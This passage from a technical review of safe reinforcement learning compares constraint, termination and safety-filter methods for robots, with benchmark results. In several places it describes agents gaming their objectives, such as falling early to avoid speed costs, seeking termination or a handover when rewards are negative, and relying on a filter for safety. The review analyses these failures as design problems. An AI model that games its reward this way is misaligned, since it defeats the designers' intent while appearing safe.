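That bonus applies near the limit and favours actions with a large effect on cost. Its formula uses the absolute size of the effect, so by itself it rewards raising the cost as much as lowering it. The barrier has to outweigh the bonus for actions that raise the cost.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four robots with speed constraints, using six seeds. They set each cost limit to half the cost of an agent trained without constraints. IPO is an older method that also uses a logarithmic barrier. Each cell gives the return, then the cost.

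| Robot and cost limit | TRPO with a multiplier | IPO | Proactive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,342 / 239 |
| Walker, 333 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,138 / 344 | 3,572 / 313 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,966 / 505 | 3,752 / 449 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,835 / 476 | 3,747 / 432 |

The proactive method met the cost limit on all four robots and had the highest return of any method that did so, including four others not in the table. IPO exceeded the limit on three robots, which suggests that an early penalty is not enough by itself. The cost limits were in the hundreds, so these results provide little evidence about tasks where almost any cost is unacceptable.

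### When the limit is close to zero

With a cost limit of zero, the Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because the measured cost is never below the limit. One bad period early in training can therefore raise the penalty so much that the agent becomes permanently too cautious.

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO for this case. At each update, it calculates how much a small policy change could reduce the cost and requires only a fraction $\beta$ of that reduction. The agent can use the rest of the change to increase reward. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal version becomes CPO.

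The practical version combines a step that increases reward with one that reduces cost. Suppose the cost step would lower the predicted cost by 2 and the reward step would raise it by 1. With $\beta = 0.75$, the update has to lower the predicted cost by $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$, so it weights the cost step at $2.5/3 \approx 83\%$ and the reward step at 17%. If the reward step already lowers the cost enough, it gets all the weight. For finite problems, Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal version with $\beta$ below 1 converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

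Each method was trained for 20 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of zero. The table gives the average return, counting any episode with a violation as 0, followed by the share of episodes without a violation. In Car Circle, the car has to drive in a circle without leaving a marked area.

| Method | Car Circle | PointGoal2 | CarGoal2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 99% | 1.6 / 68% | 1.4 / 66% |
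| CPO | 0.96 / 99% | −1.3 / 86% | −0.73 / 82% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 11 / 81% | 0.09 / 79% | 0.23 / 75% |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 0.96 / 91% | −1.8 / 81% | −0.59 / 69% |
| RCPO | 10 / 90% | −0.01 / 85% | 0.21 / 77% |

On the two goal tasks, SB-TRPO was the only method in the table to make much progress, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation. CPO was safer, but its reward was negative. On an easier speed-limit task with Hopper, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO, with no violations.

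The return measure is also flawed because it counts an episode with a violation as 0, which lowers the score of an agent that usually earns a positive return but raises the score of one that usually earns a negative return. The share of episodes without a violation is easier to interpret. By that measure, none of these methods is close to safe on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when using the policy.

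### Tasks made only of constraints

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, remove the task reward altogether. They describe the task with constraint functions $g_m$, whose expected totals must be at least zero, and solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \sum_m \lambda_m\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g_m(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

(The paper shows a maximum over $\lambda$, but its algorithm minimises over $\lambda$.) The multipliers replace weights that a designer would otherwise have to tune. For example, to limit the probability of an event at the last step to $p$, the designer sets $g$ at that step to $p - 1$ if the event happens and to $p$ if it does not, and sets $g$ to 0 on earlier steps.

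Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, learned to stand up from arbitrary poses. The constraints covered each leg's final position, falls, body contact with the floor, hip joint speed and the body's final tilt. Adding the speed constraint reduced the highest joint speed from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second, and adding the tilt constraint reduced the final tilt from about 4 degrees to 0.06. The trained policy stood the real robot up from all 19 poses tested.

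Five hand-designed rewards failed to bring the simulated robot to its target pose. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could work, and five attempts are too few to suggest it. PPO with a multiplier also failed, as did CaT, the graded form of termination. CaT is probably a poor fit because many of the constraints apply only at the last step, when the agent has almost no future reward left to lose.

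With this approach, the designer still has to set a threshold for each constraint. The multipliers for leg position, floor contact and joint speed rose throughout training, which suggests that the robot never fully met those constraints. For tasks with no natural threshold, such as walking as fast as possible, Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining constraints with a reward.

### Choosing between a constraint and termination

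A constraint is the better choice when some cost is tolerable and the agent incurs it often enough to measure. Examples are battery use, motor wear and time over a speed limit. A hundred episodes usually give a good estimate of an average cost of around 25 per episode, so the multiplier can respond to real changes.

The same method works badly for a limit of one fall per thousand episodes, because the multiplier would mostly respond to chance. If the robot fell at exactly that rate, about 90% of batches of a hundred episodes would contain no falls, and the multiplier would drop slightly after each. The other batches would show a rate of at least 1%, ten times the limit, and the multiplier would jump.

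The best objection to constraints is that a policy can meet them on average while some episodes are very unsafe, as happened on the double pendulum. Tracking the remaining budget within each episode largely solves this, but then an episode under budget can no longer make up for one over it. Constraints also don't always perform better, as results on the hazard tasks in OmniSafe's benchmark show.

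Termination with a penalty is the better choice when a failure is irreversible, such as a fall that breaks the robot. The agent can learn from a single fall, without estimating how often falls happen. The best argument for a constraint is that the designer may find it easier to state an acceptable probability of a fall than to choose a penalty. For rare failures, though, the multiplier can't enforce that probability reliably, so someone would have to check it in many test episodes.

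Many robots need both methods, and Ishihara and colleagues used both, ending episodes at a fall or when a hip joint moved too fast. Combining them creates a risk, because ending an episode also cuts off future costs. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step and incurs a cost of 1 on 20% of steps. If $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the cost, the average net reward per step is $1 - 0.2\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds 5. If $\lambda$ overshoots to 6, staying upright is worth −20 with $\gamma = 0.99$, and the robot gets a higher return by falling unless the termination penalty is above 20. The designer therefore has to set the penalty for the highest value $\lambda$ reaches during training, which may be well above the value it settles at.

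## Do these methods protect anything while the agent is still learning?

A penalty or a termination comes after the violation, so it can only discourage later ones. An agent with no prior knowledge can't tell which actions are dangerous until some of them have led to violations.

An agent can fail tens of thousands of times during training. Daneshmand and colleagues counted about 37,600 falls on Ant while PPO trained for 8 million steps, or about one fall every 213 steps. If each reset took 12 seconds, as it did for Ha and colleagues' real robot, the resets alone would take more than five days.

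Termination limits the damage within an episode, but it can increase the number of failures. Suppose an untrained robot falls after 50 steps. Over 1,000 steps, it falls once if the simulation leaves it on the ground, but 20 times if every fall ends the episode and the robot starts again. The extra falls matter much more on a real robot than in simulation. Termination reduces violations that an agent can keep repeating, such as driving through hazards, because it stops the episode at the first one.

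Preventing violations during training requires prior knowledge, which often comes from earlier failures. SMBPO's agent learned from violations simulated by a model, but that model first had to be trained on real experience. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer first needed data from 1,000 episodes of random actions.

A more direct approach is to stop the agent before it commits a violation. A predictor estimates how dangerous each proposed action is, and a fallback policy takes control when the estimate is too high. If the learner treats this handover as a termination, the agent can learn from near misses instead of violations.

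### Treating a handover as a termination

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced a method of this kind called SAILR. It needs a backup policy $\mu$ that is safe from the starting state but doesn't have to be good at the task. It also needs an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the probability of a violation if the agent takes action $a$ now and the backup controls everything afterwards, with later violations discounted. The backup takes over when

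$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the risk if the backup acts straight away and $\eta$ is a threshold.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.05 and the backup policy for a car is to brake. On a clear road, accelerating carries a risk of 3% and braking 1%, so the agent may accelerate. Near an obstacle, accelerating carries a risk of 20% and braking 1%, so the backup takes over. If the car is already sliding on ice, steering might carry a risk of 55% and braking 60%, so the agent keeps control because the backup would do no better. A rule based only on the size of the risk would switch to the backup here too, which would stop the agent from learning how to handle a slide.

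When the backup takes over, it steers the real system to safety. The learner's record, however, ends with the action the agent proposed and a reward of −1, so the agent is penalized for an action that was never carried out.

A reward of −1 is enough because the punishment comes immediately. The large penalties in earlier sections had to make up for the delay between a fatal mistake and the violation. If that delay is zero and rewards are between 0 and 1, any penalty above zero is sufficient under the formula of Thomas and colleagues. SAILR also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so an agent that avoids handovers never has a total reward below 0. If every step had a negative reward instead, the agent could gain by provoking a handover, just as it can gain by crashing.

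The argument also requires every state to have at least one action that does not trigger a handover. SAILR's rule guarantees this for any $\eta \ge 0$, because the least dangerous action is never riskier than the backup's action.

Wagener and colleagues prove separate limits on the risk during and after training. If $\bar Q$ never understates the danger, the probability of a violation during training is at most

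$$\bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of 0.05 adds 5 to this limit, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To add at most 5 percentage points, the threshold has to be 0.0005 or less.

Once the backup is removed, the limit on the agent's risk rises by $\varepsilon/R$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible in the modified problem and $R$ is the penalty for a handover. If the agent falls short by half a unit, out of a possible 100, the limit rises by 50 percentage points when $R = 1$ and by half a percentage point when $R = 100$. But a larger penalty weakens the guarantee on performance. The possible loss of return is proportional to the probability that the best policy would trigger a handover, multiplied by $R + 1/(1-\gamma)$. Raising $R$ from 1 to 100 increases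 this second factor from 101 to 200.

In the experiments, HalfCheetah had to run forward while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had far fewer violations during training than either CPO or PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and its final policies performed about as well as CPO's.

One version of SAILR used a simple rule that predicted the height of the body part after the next action. It had no violations in training, but its finished policy was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably blocked every action in some states. An agent may then do best by collecting reward on the way to such a state and letting the backup take over, which is safe only while the backup is present. The versions that planned several steps ahead were safe with and without the backup.

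### What a handover should be worth

With a reward of −1, a handover is worse than any other option, even if the fallback policy would do the task fairly well. For example, if the fallback would earn 40 from the current state and the only other safe route would earn 10, SAILR's agent learns to take the route worth 10.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the terminal reward an estimate of what the fallback would earn. In its method, SOOPER, the fallback is a cautious policy that can already do the task to some extent, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent hands over to the fallback only if it can't find a safe way to earn more.

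SOOPER also learns a model of the environment, with an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. On the real system, the agent may take action $a_t$ as long as

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t \hat Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $d$ is the budget. $\hat Q_c$ is the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the fallback, plus a charge for the model's uncertainty. For example, ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has used 15. An action with a predicted cost of 4 and an uncertainty charge of 2 brings the total to 21, so the agent may take it. An unfamiliar action with the same predicted cost and a charge of 8 brings the total to 27, so the fallback takes over. As data accumulates, the charge shrinks and the agent may be allowed to take that action.

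The policy trains inside the learned model, where violations do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the rule would trigger the fallback, and the agent receives a deliberately low estimate of the fallback's return from that state. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because those visits produce the data needed to relax the rule.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that:

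- random disturbances to the system are independent and follow a normal distribution;
- the next state, reward and cost change smoothly with the state and action, at rates whose limits are known;
- the system's behaviour belongs to a class of functions simple enough to learn from limited data, with a known limit on its complexity;
- the fallback meets the budget in every model consistent with the prior knowledge, and its expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best constrained policy;
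- the true behaviour of the system always lies within the model's stated uncertainty.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about the fallback, which requires the designer to already have a safe policy. It shows that the agent can then improve on that policy without losing its safety. The limit applies only to the expected cost, and Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees about particular unsafe states to future work.

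SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks tested, even though the fallback had been trained with slightly wrong physics. The tests used five seeds per task and usually averaged costs over 128 episodes. SOOPER also matched or beat the reward of every other method that met the budget, including SAILR. It still stayed within the budget when random noise, which violates the first assumption, changed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

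The team also trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions per second. Over five runs, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the fallback, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. In a second experiment, they trained the fallback on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of in a simulator, and the car again improved within the budget.

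Without terminations in the learned model, the agent still had high costs on the two tasks tested, because it had no signal that its actions would trigger the fallback. In a second comparison, Wendl and colleagues kept the protection on the real system but replaced termination with CRPO, a constrained algorithm that learns directly from costs. This version learned more slowly and earned less reward. When a good fallback is available, ending the episode when it takes over therefore seems to teach the agent more effectively than a cost constraint does.

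All of SOOPER's results come from agents that could still call the fallback. The agents called it less often as training went on, but the results do not show how safe they would be without it.

### How interventions distort learning

Ending the learner's record at each handover discards everything that happens afterwards, which can be wasteful if handovers are frequent. In Daneshmand and colleagues' SafeExplorer method, the recovery controller was active on about 28% of training steps in Ant. SafeExplorer therefore lets the episode continue after a successful recovery, but this creates a problem for PPO, which assumes that the agent chose every action in its data.

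Suppose a robot is leaning forward and the agent proposes to lean further. The recovery controller straightens the robot instead, and the robot keeps walking and earns a high return. If the software records the proposed action, the agent learns that leaning further leads to a high return. If it records the controller's action, PPO treats an action the agent would almost never choose as a sample of the agent's own behaviour.

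The usual correction weights each action by how much more or less likely it is under the agent's policy than under the controller's. Many recovery controllers always choose the same action in a given state, so they have no probability density and the weight is undefined.

Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the learner can leave the controller's actions out of the policy update:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t \text{ in the safe region}]\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, G\Big]$$

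Here $J$ is the expected return of the agent and controller together, and $G$ is the return of the whole episode, including rewards after a recovery. The formula holds because the probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Changing the agent's policy changes only the factors for the agent's actions, so the controller's factors drop out of the gradient.

They write that SAILR also leaves this bias uncorrected. That criticism doesn't seem to apply, because the data SAILR records for the learner stops at the handover and contains only actions the agent proposed.

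SafeExplorer makes two further changes to PPO. One changes how it calculates the value of the state where the controller takes over. Rewards during a recovery count as zero for learning, so a successful recovery that takes $k$ steps gives this state a value of $\gamma^k V(s_{t+k})$. If the robot recovers to a healthy state worth 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-step recovery gives the takeover state a value of 82. The average recovery on Ant took 159 steps, which would reduce that value to 20. This discounting gives the agent a reason to avoid interventions, even without an added penalty. A failed recovery ends the episode with a negative reward.

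The other change trains the agent to imitate the controller's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

The table gives the average number of falls during training over ten seeds. The second method uses the same recovery controller as SafeExplorer but records the agent's proposed action at each intervention. The last row also includes the falls from training SafeExplorer's recovery controller.

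| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Go1 falls | Ant falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 17,458 | 37,600 | 259 |
| Recovery with proposed actions recorded | 1,298 | 1,753 | 51,987 | 76 |
| CPO | 17 | 37,364 | 838 | 1,153 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 9 | 12,859 | 3,586 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 830 | 866 | 2,698 |
| SafeExplorer with controller training | 183 | 6,299 | 18,589 | 2,698 |

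SafeExplorer also received more reward than both constrained methods on the other two robots. On HalfCheetah, it received 3,855, compared with about 2,750 for each constrained method.

If the recovery controller already exists, SafeExplorer is about as safe as the best constrained method on HalfCheetah and Ant, and much safer on Go1. If the controller has to be trained first, SafeExplorer has more falls in total than either constrained method on HalfCheetah and Ant. Training the controller in simulation would keep those extra falls from damaging a real robot, but the controller would then have to work on the real one.

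Daneshmand and colleagues also tested a version that updated the policy on every step, as if the agent had chosen all the actions. It had 11 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, 5.2 times as many on Ant and 3.4 times as many on Go1. However, it also lacked SafeExplorer's other two changes. Correcting only the policy update gave the lowest reward of any version on HalfCheetah. On Ant, where nearly 9% of recoveries failed, imitating successful recoveries raised the reward the most, by about 2,500.

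An unreliable recovery controller can be worse than none. On Walker2D, controllers that often failed led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone, and the robot did not learn its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing the controller from dangerous starting positions before using it in training.

### Do agents come to depend on the protection?

A safety filter can prevent violations so reliably that the agent never learns to avoid them. In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with several kinds of filter and ten seeds per setting. They then tested each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without. They concluded that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that penalizing them each time it intervenes makes this less likely.

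The table shows results for PPO on a two-dimensional docking task, where the spacecraft had to slow down as it approached its target. The filter switched to a backup controller when the spacecraft was about to leave a predefined safe region.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter | Violations per episode without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or punishment | 60% | 47% | 132 |
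| No filter, violations punished | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no punishment | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, interventions punished | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, its actions recorded as the agent's | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Agents that were not punished for the filter's interventions during training depended on it for safety. Without it, they broke a safety limit on about two thirds of their steps. This dependence was not apparent from success rates alone, which fell by only two points when the filter was removed. Punishing interventions almost eliminated the violations.

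Agents punished for violations without a filter were just as safe once trained, but they had no protection while they learned. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward function generally matters more than a filter during training. The filter may still have helped with the task, since agents succeeded 89% of the time with both the filter and punishment, and 68% with punishment alone. Differences between random seeds could explain part of that gap.

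The last row fits Daneshmand and colleagues' later explanation for biased learning. Recording the filter's actions as the agent's own severely hurt PPO's performance on this task and on the pendulum, where the agent averaged a return of 307 out of 1,000 without the filter. SAC, which can learn from actions its policy did not choose, scored 985 on the pendulum when the filter's actions were recorded the same way.

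Punishing agents for interventions did not always keep them from depending on the filter. One filter predicted the backup controller's path instead of using a predefined safe region. When this filter was removed on the same docking task, success fell from 73% to 46% for agents trained with punishment and from 92% to 34% for agents trained without it. In the three-dimensional version of the task, the punished agents did as well without the filter as with it.

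More recent results suggest that an agent that learns to imitate its recovery controller can also become less dependent on it. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched off Ant's recovery controller after training, SafeExplorer's policy scored 3,124, while the best of the other versions and methods they tested scored 1,215. The main difference was that SafeExplorer's agent had learned to copy successful recoveries, so it could perform some of them itself.

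## Which environments are used to test these methods?

Researchers test these methods almost entirely in simulation, and the choice of environment can affect which method looks best. Environments differ in whether a violation ends the episode, and some also reward the agent for staying safe as part of the task reward.

Safety Gym is one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, according to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). OpenAI built it on software that stopped receiving updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it on maintained software and added new robots, speed-limit tasks, camera input and tasks with several agents.

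| Family | What the agent does | What counts as a cost | Does a violation end the episode by default? | What a score can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids and mazes | Walks to a goal | A step in lava or a marked cell | Lava usually does, a marked cell may not | Where and why a method goes wrong | Whether the method works on a complex robot |
| Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium navigation | Reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box | A step in a hazard area or touching an obstacle | No | How much return the agent gives up to lower its average cost | How the agent would behave if its first mistake were its last |
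| Safety-Gymnasium velocity | Moves forward as fast as it can | A step above the speed limit | No, but a fall ends it for most robots | Whether the agent obeys a limit that conflicts with its reward | Whether it can avoid hazards that it has to detect |
| MuJoCo locomotion | Walks, runs or hops | A fall | Yes, for most robots | How often the robot falls while learning | Whether the method can enforce a limit that conflicts with the task |
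| GPU-parallel robot simulators | Walks, climbs or handles objects | Too much torque or contact force, or a bad posture | The designer decides | How often the robot breaks each limit | Whether a real robot would keep to the same limits |

### Grids and mazes

A grid is small enough that researchers can plot every path and see what the agent has learned. The best-known collection is DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), but Ray and colleagues point out that only one of its environments measures safe exploration. Many researchers therefore build their own grids.

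Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) built a maze with one, two or three rooms for *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 on every step. Each step in a marked cell has a cost of 1, and the budget is 5 per episode. Reaching the goal ends the episode, but entering a marked cell does not.

Every algorithm tested could reach the goal when no cells were marked. With marked cells, PPO and TRPO with PID multipliers reached the goal within budget in over 80% of attempts in the one-room maze. Only the paper's own method exceeded 60% in the two-room maze, and it exceeded 30% in the three-room maze. Several of the other algorithms avoided the marked cells so strongly that they got stuck in corners.

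Girstl and colleagues suspect that these algorithms explored too little, since their own agent took a random action a quarter of the time. They also tuned their method but left most of the others on default settings, so the measured gap between methods may be larger than the true one.

### Navigation in Safety Gym

Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which moves in a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can do three tasks: reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. Level 1 of each task has some hazards, and level 2 has many more. PointGoal2, for example, is the goal task for the Point robot at level 2. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent can't memorise a route.

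The hazards are fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects, wrong buttons, and circles on the ground that the robot can drive through. By default, the total cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the usual cost limit of 25 allows unsafe interactions on 2.5% of steps. Because the cost depends only on the number of unsafe steps, a robot that sits in one hazard circle for 25 steps has the same cost as one that knocks into 25 vases for a step each.

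Ray and colleagues ran the first comparison in 2019, with three seeds and a cost limit of 25. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million. The table shows results averaged over all 18 environments with hazards, as percentages of PPO's.

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
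| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The methods using Lagrange multipliers brought the cost close to the limit but lost most of the return. CPO achieved a higher return, but its cost stayed far above the limit, the opposite of the result in the 2017 paper that introduced it. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original version used to shape the cost.

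A low cost can mean that the robot is barely moving. PPO learned to walk on the Doggo tasks, but when trained with a Lagrange multiplier, its average return was 0% of the unconstrained level. In 2023, Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms on DoggoGoal2, and seven had zero cost and a return below 0.1, compared with 42 for PPO.

### How much the code matters

Part of CPO's poor result in 2019 seems to come from OpenAI's implementation. Ji and colleagues compared it with the one in their own library, SafePO. On PointGoal1, the average cost was 2.0 times the limit with OpenAI's version and 1.1 times with SafePO's, with almost the same return. On PointButton1, the cost fell from 3.0 times the limit to 1.6 times with SafePO's version, but the return also fell, from 70% of PPO's to 12%.

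Implementations can differ just as much when they all meet the limit. On the humanoid speed-limit task, CPO earned 5%, 36% or 71% of PPO's return, depending on which of three libraries ran it. A new method's reported advantage over CPO may therefore be due as much to the implementations as to the methods.

OmniSafe, a larger library with many of the same developers, reduces this problem by giving researchers a common set of algorithms to compare against. Girstl and colleagues took most of their baselines from it. According to OmniSafe's *Safety Gymnasium Environment*, when an episode ends, the environment resets automatically, returns the first observation of the next episode, and stores the true last observation separately. If a time limit ended the episode, a learner needs the stored observation so that it doesn't estimate future reward from the new starting position.

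OmniSafe also includes the early-terminated version of PPO described earlier. The termination rule is part of the algorithm, not the environment, so other algorithms in the same comparison still train on full-length episodes.

### Adding termination changes the task

The Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists truncation after 1,000 steps as the only way for an episode of a goal task to end. Researchers who want to study termination in these tasks have to modify them, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues did by ending the episode when the agent touches a hazard.

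Ending the episode at the first hazard changes the scores even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of entering a hazard on each step. With this rule, an average episode lasts about 100 steps instead of 1,000, so the robot collects about a tenth of the reward. Its cost per episode also falls to at most 1. To compare it fairly with an agent trained on full episodes, both must be scored under the same ending rule.

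Termination can also encourage violations in tasks with a steady penalty, such as Girstl and colleagues' maze. If marked cells ended the episode in that maze, an agent that couldn't find the goal would do best by walking straight into one, unless the termination penalty was above about 1.

The reward for progress makes PPO's return a poor measure of what a safe agent could earn. Safety Gym's standard tasks give a bonus proportional to the distance gained towards the goal. A robot that backs away from a hazard loses some of this bonus but earns it back later, so a detour mainly takes extra time. If the direct route to each goal takes 50 steps and the safe route takes 80, the robot reaches 20 goals in an episode by the direct route and 12 by the safe one. Taking the safe route therefore lowers the return by about 40%, although the robot may be driving as well as possible without touching a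 hazard.

### Speed limits and falls

Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks add a speed limit to standard walking robots from Gymnasium. Each step above the limit has a cost of 1. In Ji and colleagues' tests, unconstrained PPO broke the limit on about 90% or more of steps with four of the six robots, so the constraint conflicts with the reward.

The speed limit is still an easy constraint to learn, because the robot can measure its own speed. The eight constrained algorithms met the cost limit in 44 of 48 combinations of algorithm and robot. On level 1 navigation tasks, they met it in fewer than half of 160 combinations. Many of the navigation costs were more than twice the limit, so not all of these failures were near misses, which an algorithm that settles exactly at the limit would have about half the time.

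The reward in these tasks also depends partly on safety. For Hopper, the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, lists a default bonus of 1 for every step the robot stays healthy, and a fall ends the episode. A robot that stood still for 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, would earn about 1,000. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the best constrained Hopper agents earned about 1,700, or 72% of PPO's 2,378. If both kinds of agent stayed up for the whole episode, the constrained ones earned only about half as much as PPO for moving. Removing this alive bonus, as Thomas and colleagues did, or at least reporting the return without it, would make it easier to see what a safety method adds.

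An agent can also appear safe because it falls early. Wagner and colleagues tested C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, on the Hopper task with a cost limit of zero. No episode contained a speed violation, but the average return was only 4.2. The robot receives a bonus of 1 per step, so a return this low probably means that it fell almost immediately, ending the episode before it could go too fast. Falling has no cost in this task.

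In other locomotion tests, a fall counts as the violation. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) counted falls by Ant and Walker2d over 5 million training steps. Their method, SHAPO, makes policy updates more cautious by calculating each one from a slightly worse version of the current policy. It reduced falls for the algorithms they added it to.

A fall ends the episode, so each episode has at most one, and the total number of falls depends on how long the robot stays up. A robot that falls every 200 steps falls 25,000 times in 5 million steps, and one that falls every 1,000 steps falls 5,000 times. This total measures safety only during training.

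### Limits on torque, force and posture

GPU-parallel simulators, such as the one Chane-Sane and colleagues used, run thousands of simulated robots at once. Limits on torque, footfall force and body tilt represent damage to a real machine better than a coloured circle marking a hazard on the floor does. However, each team chooses its own robot and limits, so results can't be compared directly across teams. Keeping torque violations to 0.5% of the time on one robot may be harder than keeping them to 0.1% on another.

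Safety-Gymnasium has a few shared tasks of this type, but they limit only joint angles. One robot hand throws a ball and another catches it. In the easier version, one joint of the forefinger can move 20 degrees either way but has to stay within 10. The harder version limits three joints of the same finger. The cost is 1 on any step when a joint is outside its allowed range, no matter how far.

With Constraints as Terminations, the simulation continues after a violation, but other designers reset the robot as soon as it falls or its body gets too low. A robot that is reset early spends little time in bad postures, so its share of time over the limit may be lower even if it gets into those postures just as often.

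### Which tasks are still hard

Level 2 navigation is still hard when the aim is zero violations. The table adds to the results from Wagner and colleagues described earlier, and its "safest method" is whichever of their 11 methods had the most violation-free episodes. PPO's return comes from separate tests by Ji and colleagues.

| Task | PPO's return | SB-TRPO's return | SB-TRPO's violation-free episodes | Safest method's return | Safest method's violation-free episodes |
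|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 68% | −2.5 | 88% |
| CarGoal2 | 31.6 | 2.1 | 66% | −2.1 | 89% |
| PointPush2 | 1.39 | 0.43 | 79% | −0.57 | 84% |
| CarPush2 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 71% | −1.4 | 93% |

On the goal tasks, SB-TRPO earned less than a tenth of PPO's return. The safest methods had negative returns there, which means that the robot moved away from its goals more than towards them. Even with these methods, the robot had a violation in at least one episode in ten.

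The zero limit is only part of the difficulty. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15 for the other methods, returns on the harder tasks rose modestly and safety clearly got worse. They suggest that learning is hard for all the methods because costs occur rarely and estimates based on limited experience are noisy.

The button tasks may be harder still. The Point robot has to reach particular buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, hazards and wrong buttons (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). In results from 2023, all eight of Ji and colleagues' constrained algorithms exceeded the cost limit with a small racing car on the level 1 version, and none earned more than 2% of PPO's return. Mani and colleagues still used PointButton1 as a test in 2026, with a stricter cost limit of 10.

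Among the walking robots, Mani and colleagues found Walker2d harder than Ant. SHAPO lowered the 95th percentile of falls per episode on Ant, but on Walker2d this figure stayed close to one, so at least about 5% of episodes still ended in a fall.

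## What would show that safety improved without a loss of task performance?

Ending episodes at the first violation can make an agent look safer while it becomes more dangerous. Suppose an agent commits 10 violations in each 1,000-step episode. After the designer adds termination, each episode ends at step 50 with a single violation. Violations per episode have fallen from 10 to 1, but the rate has doubled from one every 100 steps to one every 50. Over a million training steps, the agent would commit 20,000 violations instead of 10,000.

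If an episode ends at its first violation, it can contain at most one, so the cost per episode barely differs between a careful agent and a reckless one. If the chance of a violation is $p$ on each step, an episode of up to 1,000 steps contains one with probability $1-(1-p)^{1000}$. Raising $p$ tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, raises this probability from 99.3% to practically 100%, which changes the cost per episode by less than 1%.

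The violation rate can also mislead in the opposite direction. A robot might drive for 190 steps between hazard zones and take 10 steps to cross each one, so it is in violation on 5% of steps. If every entry ends the episode, the same driving produces one violation in 191 steps, or about 0.5%. The rate drops about tenfold even though the robot enters hazards just as often. Counting hazard entries as well as steps in violation avoids this error.

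Trained policies can be compared fairly by switching off termination at violations, running every policy for the same maximum number of steps, and measuring the share of episodes with at least one violation. This measure doesn't depend on what happens after the first violation, so it also works when a fall leaves a robot unable to continue. Later violations are worth recording separately, because an agent trained with termination was never trained on what to do after a violation.

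### What to measure

| Measurement | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Violations per step, and their total over training | Short episodes hide frequent violations |
| Share of test episodes with a violation, with termination switched off | The policy looks safe only because the rule stops it |
| Task success, and task reward without penalties or added bonuses | The policy is safe because it has given up on the task |
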